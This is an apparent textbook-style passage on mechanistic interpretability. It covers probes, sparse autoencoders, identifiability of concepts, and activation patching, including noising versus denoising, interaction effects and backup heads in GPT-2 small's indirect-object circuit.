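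Large units, such as whole layers, are easy to search but reveal little. If a researcher replaces a whole layer's activations with those from another prompt, the model gives its output for that other prompt. Single neurons are small enough to be informative, and a program can try them one by one. A layer with n neurons has 2^n − 1 groups of neurons, which is too many to try. There are infinitely many directions, so finding one requires a search tool, and the direction it finds may depend as much on the tool as on the network. If the researcher already has a hypothesis about the variable, the tool can look for a subspace that behaves like that variable when values are swapped between runs, which is part of testing a proposed algorithm.

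Most researchers stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis because they seemed to respond to unrelated things, but that judgment is now disputed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what MLP neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is consistent even though its inputs seem unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so an interpretable neuron may be only part of a variable.

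Cammarata (2026) goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Mowshowitz calls the work important but warns against comparing this 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two measure different things.

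### What a probe shows

A probe is a classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one, for example as harmful or harmless.
2. Run the network on them and record the activations h at one layer.
3. Train the classifier on some of the texts. A linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts "harmful" if the result is positive.
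4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining texts.

High probe accuracy means that the label can be decoded from the layer, but not that the network uses it. In the two-neuron model, a probe with weights ½ and −½ decodes chem perfectly. Suppose the next layer produces a refusal whenever n1 + n2 is above some threshold. The variable chem cancels out of that sum, so it has no effect on refusals.

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe misses information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. A more powerful probe can detect some of that information, but it may also learn the task from its labels and compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the activations.

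Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, ask whether a language model learns to represent the hidden variables that generated its training text. They use causal inference to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. They trained a transformer on programs of 6 to 10 commands that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each example contained the starting grid, the final grid and the commands, but not the grids in between. Knowing those grids would help predict the text. For example, if the robot is one space short of its final position before the last command, that command is probably "move".

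The rules of the grid world affect the probe's accuracy through the network's training text, the probe's training labels and the test labels. Only the path through the network's training text matters here. Let acc(R, S) be the accuracy when the network learned from text generated by rules R and the probe's labels follow rules S. With true rules M and alternative rules M′, the estimand is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

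or how much accuracy would fall if the network had learned from a different world. Measuring this directly requires training a second network, which is expensive for large models. Jin and Rinard keep the original network and train a second probe, on labels that follow M′. This gives acc(M, M′). If acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), then acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) can only understate the estimand, so a positive difference means that the network's training contributed to the probe's success.

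That condition is an assumption, because checking it would require the second network. It is plausible if, say, M′ swaps "turn left" and "turn right", because the two worlds are then mirror images. Jin and Rinard conclude that their network does represent the intermediate grids, including for new sequences of commands. The method is hard to apply to ordinary language because, as they point out, nobody knows what text would look like in a world where "dog" is an adverb. It also traces an effect from the training data to the activations, so it doesn't show whether the activations affect what the network writes.

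### Decodable but unused

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in models that reason in internal vectors. Before answering, such a model feeds its own activation vector back in as the next input several times, instead of writing out its reasoning in words. Earlier researchers had decoded these vectors in two models. In Coconut they found candidate routes through a graph, apparently narrowing toward the right one, and in CODI they found the intermediate results of arithmetic problems. They took these patterns as evidence of how the models reason.

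Aswal and colleagues trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small, along with a control that uses extra learned tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. The control showed the same narrowing pattern as Coconut, and the correct intermediate results could be decoded from it more often than from CODI. These patterns can therefore arise without feeding vectors back.

The researchers then removed the vectors. Coconut's accuracy on graph problems hardly changed, going from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model did not need the vectors from which the routes could be decoded. Its accuracy on arithmetic dropped from 35.7% to 7.7%. But removing the vectors raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1% in a variant of Coconut trained with the stages of its curriculum partly mixed.

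Removing the vectors can't by itself show that they had no influence when present, because the model might have another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues also copied vectors from a run on one problem into a run on another. On graph problems, this did nothing to bring back the first problem's answer. On arithmetic, copying all the vectors had a strong effect in both Coconut and CODI. The same kind of vector can therefore matter for one task but not another, which decoding alone would not reveal.

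### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f gives the strength of every feature, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Training minimizes

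‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S(f) penalizes using many features and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest strengths.

The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, so the activation is x = x̂ + e for some error e. In causal terms, e is another variable that affects later layers, and nobody has interpreted it. If a researcher switches off a "harm" feature and the model still refuses a request, the information about harm may have been in e.

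Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, show that part of this error comes from missing information. They trained SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Increasing the number of features from 768 to 98,304 reduced the average squared error only from 2.72 to 1.14. They then added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Adding a feature that had no close match in the smaller SAE, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", usually improved the reconstruction.

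*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), an earlier post on the experiments, reports that about 35% of the features in larger dictionaries are new, which others have repeated as "a third". When the dictionary grows from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the features in the larger one (43%) are new. Both percentages depend on the cutoff for a close match, a cosine similarity of 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1), which the post describes as somewhat arbitrary.

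A larger dictionary can represent combinations of factors instead of the factors themselves. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the nine, even though the six are the real factors. Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task.

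The random seed also affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 SAEs on GPT-2, where a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

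Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run. The two-neuron example has the same ambiguity, because harm and chem span the same plane as n1 and n2, and an autoencoder might learn either pair of axes. Finding an interpretable feature does not prove that the axes are right, since SAEs can yield plausible explanations even on networks with random weights. Reported results should therefore include a random-weight network as a control.

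### What makes hidden factors recoverable

The ambiguity of axes is a general problem. Let c be the list of true factors and suppose the activations are x = Ac for some unknown matrix A. For any invertible matrix R,

x = (AR⁻¹)(Rc)

so the mixtures Rc explain the activations exactly as well as c does. Requiring the factors to be statistically independent does not always help. If harm and chem are independent and follow the same bell curve, then n1 and n2 are independent of each other too. If the map from factors to activations can be curved, there are even more solutions.

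Causal representation learning is the study of which extra assumptions or data make the factors identifiable. The extra data usually come from interventions on the factors, or from pairs of cases in which only some of the factors differ. The best achievable result is normally recovery "up to permutation and scaling", which means that each learned coordinate is one true factor multiplied by a nonzero constant, in an unknown order. For example, a method might return −2 × chem and 0.5 × harm. This separates the two factors, but the researcher still has to work out which is which and in what units.

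*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result for pairs of texts. The two texts in a pair differ in some concepts but not all, and the method doesn't require knowing which. It uses the difference between their activation vectors, δz. If activations are a linear function of the concepts, then δz = A δc for some matrix A, where δc lists the changes in the concepts. Concepts that stay the same within a pair contribute nothing to δz, so the method has to separate only the concepts that differ in at least one pair.

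An encoder r turns δz into estimated concept changes and a decoder q turns these back into a difference vector. Both are linear apart from an added constant. Training solves

minimize E‖δz − q(r(δz))‖² subject to E‖r(δz)‖₀ ≤ β

where ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries and E is the average over pairs. In words, the autoencoder must reproduce each difference while using few concept changes on average.

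Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in harm, a third only in chemistry and a third in both. Described by the true concepts, a pair contains 4/3 changes on average. Described by n1 and n2, it contains 2, because a change in harm alone already moves both neurons. The limit on changes therefore selects the true concepts. The proof extends this to any number of concepts, given three conditions besides linearity:

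- The varying concepts must have linearly independent directions in the activations, so there can't be more of them than the vector has entries.
- The observed changes must span every combination of the varying concepts.
- For every pair of varying concepts, some text pairs must change one and leave the other alone, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

Suppose harm and chemistry always change together, by varying amounts. Each pair then shows two changes whether it is described by the true concepts or by almost any mixture of them, so sparsity no longer distinguishes the true concepts from those mixtures. More pairs of the same kind won't help. The position paper by Joshi and colleagues gives the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, the method will not recover either one separately. The concepts can be correlated, as long as each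 sometimes changes without the other.

When the conditions hold, each column of the decoder is a steering vector, which changes one concept when added to the activations. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compared the method with Gemma Scope, a public collection of ordinary SAEs, and with probes trained on the true labels. A score of 1 means every learned coordinate tracks one labeled concept perfectly.

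| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Supervised probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's big advantage is on the correlated concepts, where the researchers built each pair so that only one of the two concepts changes. On refusal, which safety researchers care about more, the method barely beats the ordinary SAE and falls far short of the probe. The theorem also requires β to equal the true average number of changes and the encoder to have exactly one coordinate per varying concept. Neither number is known for real text, and in the experiments the encoder had as many coordinates as the activation vector.

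A model's behavior can take the place of paired texts. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that judges from a short biography whether someone earns six figures. The model answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on gender. The method groups prompts by the model's response and assumes that, for every concept, two of these groups differ only in that concept. Under this assumption, it too recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling. It looks only for concepts that affect the model's behavior, so it would ignore the chemistry variable that a probe reads well. But nobody can verify the assumption for a real model, as the researchers acknowledge.

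### Is the choice of variables subjective?

All these guarantees depend on earlier human decisions, such as which texts to pair or which responses to group. Some researchers conclude that the choice of variables is irreducibly subjective. Causal inference takes variables as given and cannot check that they mean what their names suggest. "Truthfulness" in a language model is at least as vague as "obesity", which poses the same problem for epidemiologists. Whether obesity causes death depends on whether the imagined intervention is a diet, an operation or a wasting disease, and no formula can determine which one the questioner meant.

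On this view, unsupervised methods still rely on judgment, both in the choice of data and in assumptions such as sparsity and linearity, which researchers accept because the results look right on familiar examples. The practical advice is to publish a definition of each variable and the procedure for labeling it, so that other people can check samples and object.

In a position paper, Joshi and colleagues accept that interpretability has no true list of concepts to recover, and propose judging a representation by what it allows an investigator to do. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, whether sentiment and topic are separate variables in a model depends on whether some available intervention changes one without changing the other.

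The reply seems right once a researcher has chosen a definition. If "harm" is defined as a direction, it is a matter of fact whether pushing activations along it changes refusals without changing the model's tone, and one definition can do better than another on that test. But what counts as better depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues list sparsity, generality, selectivity and faithfulness to the original model as criteria for a good unit, and weight them differently depending on whether the goal is to explain a behavior, test a hypothesis or edit the model.

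Which variables to choose depends on the researcher's purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A researcher who wants to change a model could reasonably choose neurons, while one who wants to monitor it might do better with a trained direction.

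## Measuring the effect of one component by activation patching

Activation patching is the standard method for measuring how much a chosen unit, such as an attention head, contributes to a behavior. It replaces the unit's activation in one run with the value it takes in a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the answer toward "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark, and later layers use it.

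### The procedure

Call the Colosseum prompt "clean" and the Eiffel Tower prompt "corrupted". The corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence that happens to have a different answer. The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
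3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the chosen activation with its saved value from the other run. All later layers recompute from there.
4. Compare the logit difference with those of the unpatched runs, then repeat for other components, layers and token positions.

Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, to see what breaks the answer. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, to see what restores it. A recovery score puts the results on a common scale:

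recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. The score is 1 if the patched run behaves like the clean run and 0 if it behaves like the corrupted run. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted prompt. Denoising one head raises it from −4 to −2, which gives a score of 0.25. Noising the same head lowers it from 4 to 3, which gives a score of 0.875, so the head seems to account for only 0.125 of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

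Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. Some tools reverse the scale. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, 1 means that the patch completely removed the model's preference.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that patching finds only components that process the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates components that process the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one locates those that process the language. A component that only represents "the answer is a place" has the same activation in both landmark runs, so patching it doesn't change the output, however much the model relies on it.

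The results also depend on the output measure. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probability made the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name look much more important than logit difference did. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference, but it can also mislead. A corrupted run strongly favors the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Checking the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately reveals this.

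### What each direction measures

The head in the example had an effect of 2 in one direction and 1 in the other because the two directions have different estimands. Both estimands come from causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to work out how much of a treatment's effect passes through a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to neurons and attention heads in a study of gender bias in language models.

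Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the component. Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt when M has the activation it takes on the corrupted prompt. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

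INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity for activation patching. The interaction, INT, is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network goes from its corrupted state to its clean one. In the example, PIE is 2, NIE is 1 and INT is −1.

We can use the same four outputs to split up the total effect of changing the prompt. The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), is the effect of changing the prompt while M keeps its corrupted value. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, which here is 2 + 7 − 1 = 8.

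In a neural network, Y(a′, M(a)) can be measured with one extra run, on input a′ with the component's activation set to the value it had on input a. Nobody can observe the same quantity in medicine, where it would be the outcome of an untreated patient who had the blood pressure that treatment would have given them.

Two small logical circuits show how much the results can differ between the two directions of patching. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one, and the researcher patches only A.

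| Rule for Y | Clean | A noised | A denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| (A + B)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With OR, noising A has no effect because B is still 1, so A looks irrelevant. Denoising A alone restores the output, so A looks fully responsible. With AND, noising A changes the output from 1 to 0, but denoising A has no effect while B is still 0. The two directions disagree because the corruption changes B as well as A. They would agree if B were 1 on both prompts.

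Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections in a circuit by comparing noising with denoising. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find is additive. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss parts of ORs. The two searches must be equally sensitive, or some additive connections will be misclassified.

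Noising tests whether a component is necessary while the other components are clean, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient while they are corrupted. Researchers often describe the two as tests of necessity and sufficiency, which is right only relative to those states of the other components.

A "sufficient" component may also depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron restores "Prize" because its clean activation already includes the information the head copied. Denoising the head alone fails because the word "Peace" is still missing, although noising identifies both the head and the neuron.

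### Why there is usually a route around the component

The patched component is one of many that add to the residual stream. When the prompt changes, the other contributions usually change too, and they reach later layers without passing through the patched component. Information about the prompt can also bypass it through other heads in the same layer.

Let z′ be the residual stream on the corrupted prompt just after the component has written to it. Going to the clean prompt changes the component's contribution by δ_M and everything else in the stream by δ_B. If Ψ is the function that later layers compute from the stream, the interaction is

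INT = Ψ(z′ + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_M) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B) + Ψ(z′)

If Ψ is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, every term cancels and INT is zero. Take z′ = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2. With Ψ(z) = 3z, the interaction is 9 − 3 − 6 + 0 = 0. With Ψ(z) = z², it is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that in general

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of Ψ over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if the later computation is nearly affine there or if either change is small. Transformers are not affine overall, because attention, MLPs and the normalization steps between them are all nonlinear.

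Patching the whole residual stream at every position removes the route around the patch. Then δ_B is zero and the two directions agree, but we learn little from the result, as with any whole-layer swap. Patching the whole stream at one position is more informative, but information can then bypass the patch through other positions.

How much the interaction matters in practice depends heavily on the task and model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by NIE and by PIE, and the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.10 to 0.996. The choice of direction therefore hardly affects which components look important in some cases, but changes the ranking almost completely in others.

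Compiled models showed little interaction, with none in 99 of 129 components. A program called Tracr builds these models by translating human-written code into transformer weights. Researchers like to test interpretability methods on them because the correct answer is known in advance. But a patching method could do well on compiled models and still fail on a trained model, where interactions are more common.

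### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied example of these problems comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that first mention Mary and John and then continue "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

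The researchers worked backward from the output using path patching, a more selective version of activation patching. It changes what one component sends along a chosen path and leaves its other effects unchanged. Unlike ordinary patching, it can distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that acts only through another head. The corrupted prompts kept the sentence structure but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name appeared twice.

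They described a circuit of 26 heads:

- Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice and record where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use this information to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
- Name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence.
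- Backup name movers take over when the name movers are missing.

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as this account holds, then repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause more errors. The extra sentence raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they knocked out the three they knew of at once, replacing each head's activation with its average over the corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching with those heads still knocked out, found other heads now writing the name, and labeled the eight strongest as backups.

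Their main test of the circuit, faithfulness, would not have exposed this gap. It measures how well the circuit does the task when everything outside it is knocked out. The full circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, but a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers did about as well. A stricter test, completeness, removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checks whether the two still perform alike. They did for most choices of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

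Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-examined this circuit by patching every head in both directions on 1,000 prompt pairs. The table gives some of their averages in logit-difference units, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
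| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

A researcher who used only noising would conclude that L9H6, one of the three name movers, is among the most harmful heads in the model, but denoising ranks it as the second most helpful. L9H6 helps a lot when nothing else in the model is writing "Mary", but it lowers performance when the rest of the model is working normally.

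The induction and S-inhibition heads have the opposite pattern. They help the name movers avoid copying the repeated name, which matters only if the correct name is there to copy. The corrupted prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring one of these heads has almost no effect.

### Missed causes and ambiguous effects

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces such failures to the definition of a cause behind most patching experiments: C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Philosophers have long known that this definition handles redundant causes poorly. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. In overdetermination, the rocks hit together. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but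 Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption.

The definition also makes it hard to interpret chains of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but survival did not depend on the boulder. Likewise, component A may strongly affect component B, and B may strongly affect the output, even though patching A barely changes the output. A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output would leave out A, so it would not explain how B gets its value.

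Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit included a feature that promotes the next number, but it didn't show what activates that feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the output measure. In the new circuit, detectors for particular numbers feed into detectors for lists of numbers, which feed into detectors for increasing sequences. But keeping every local cause of this kind would soon make a circuit unreadable. The new circuit also included features for citation formats, which may reflect the test data more than the behavior.

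Mueller argues that the components activation patching misses are not random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will systematically overlook those kinds. A partly redundant component should still have some effect, but researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed a cutoff, and redundancy can push an important component below it.

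Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several similar components usually add up, so each one can still be detected. The later measurements on GPT-2 partly support this. L9H9 has a nonzero effect under noising, but it is only about 11% of its effect under denoising, which may be small enough to miss in practice.

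Mueller recommends patching in both directions, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Mueller would include a component if removing it weakens the behavior or if injecting its activation produces the behavior. This rule includes A in both the OR and the AND. It still misses some backups, because each test changes only one component.

### Patching sets of components

Patching components together can reveal what single patches miss. In the OR example, noising A has no effect and noising B has no effect, but noising both lowers the output by 1. For any two components,

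effect of noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The last term is the cross-interaction between the two components, which is +1 for OR and −1 for AND. It measures how much one component's effect grows when the other is removed.

Three components have three pairwise cross-interactions and one that involves all three. In general, n components have 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions. The 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million, which is too many to measure them all. Averaging over more prompts does not remove these interactions, because they are properties of the network rather than sampling errors.

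Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how large the cross-interactions can be. Noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising every head did less damage than noising the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they seem to help, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised, so they must have been favoring the wrong name in that case. Whether these heads help the model therefore depends on the state of the circuit.

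This also affects faithfulness scores, which researchers compute by knocking out everything outside a circuit. Such a score is the noising effect of a very large set of components, so it includes the interactions within that set and between the set and the circuit.

Large interactions occur in other tasks too. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In this task, knocking out one early MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.37 and knocking out the next lowered it by 0.52, but knocking out both lowered it by 1.11. The separate effects add up to 0.89, about a fifth less than the joint effect.

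If a researcher already knows the main components, searching for their backups takes much less computation than testing every combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each candidate's effect twice, with the main components present and with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes two extra runs per candidate on each prompt.

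On the indirect-object circuit, removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed a different set of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method was therefore detecting backups for the name movers specifically, not just heads that react to any damage.

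Gong and colleagues also prove that the extra information is necessary. They construct a model with two components that have the same activation, the same output derivative and no effect when removed alone. One is a backup that affects the output only after the main components are removed, and the other never affects it. No score based on such measurements of the intact model can distinguish the two.

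*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents another method that doesn't require knowing the main components in advance. While patching a set of components, it holds some of the others, called witnesses, at fixed values. A backup that is held fixed cannot compensate for the loss of the main component, so the effect of that loss can be seen. Since the right witnesses aren't known beforehand, the method averages over many choices. This makes the search computationally feasible, but the resulting score describes a mixture of conditions rather than the intact model.

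### What self-repair might be

Self-repair is the tendency of other components to make up for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another, and called this a puzzling use of parameters because layers aren't knocked out in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair by individual heads in many models and on ordinary text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

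Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing gets repaired. In their account, some components oppose others all the time, and removing a component also removes the reason for the opposition. They studied four models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons along a scale λ, where +1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

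contribution = own + γλ

Suppose a component has own = 1 and γ = −3. At λ = 1 its contribution is −2, so it works against the correct verdict in the normal model. At λ = 0 its contribution is +1. The component follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compared only these two points would think it had switched on to help. A component that did switch on would stay at its normal level until the signal fell below some threshold.

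Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

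This is good evidence against a sudden switch on these tasks. Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves could also fit the data and that their main experiment covers only one kind of question, with a one-word answer. If they are right, some of the noise in earlier studies may have come from how those studies knocked out components. Setting an activation to zero or to its average moves each prompt a different distance along the λ scale, so the apparent repair also varies between prompts.

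The explanation of self-repair does not change the measured effect of a component. Noising the component measures the loss that remains after the other components have responded, whether they switched on or just stopped counteracting its output.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against removing the interaction to report a "pure" effect, because each way of removing it hides something. Using only denoising would remove it, since PIE contains no interaction. But of the nine heads in the indirect-object circuit that help detect the repeated name, only one is in the top 26 when heads are ranked by PIE, while all nine are when heads are ranked by NIE.

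Making the two prompts more similar also reduces the interaction. With a more limited replacement of names, the two rankings nearly matched. This was partly because both now missed the induction heads, including L5H5, which ranked second under noising with the original corrupted prompts. Patching larger units leaves fewer paths around the patch but locates the computation less precisely.

The researchers prefer to report and use the interaction (INT). A negative INT means that a component matters less when the rest of the network is working, which suggests redundancy. A positive INT with a PIE near zero means that the component helps only when others are active. In the indirect-object circuit, these patterns mostly match the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned years earlier using other methods. Measuring both effects takes only one more patched run than measuring one, so there is little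 reason not to measure both.

The sign of INT does not show which other components are involved. Three of the backup heads have a negative INT, as expected if they back up the name movers. But knocking out the name movers barely changes these three heads' effects, so they must be redundant with other components.

An interaction near zero can also mislead. Another backup head, L11H2, has an effect of −0.36 under both noising and denoising, so it looks simply harmful. Knocking out the name movers changes its effect to +0.24. INT compares the head's effect in only two states of the rest of the network, fully clean and fully corrupted, and the head can behave quite differently in between. Agreement between noising and denoising is therefore weak evidence that a component acts independently.

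The indirect-object circuit is also an unusually favorable case, because its heads fall into distinct groups that researchers already knew from knocking out several heads at once. Where a network spreads a function over many components, each INT mixes many relationships and may have no clear meaning. Researchers can still use it as a sign that a single number for the component's importance would be misleading.

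## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

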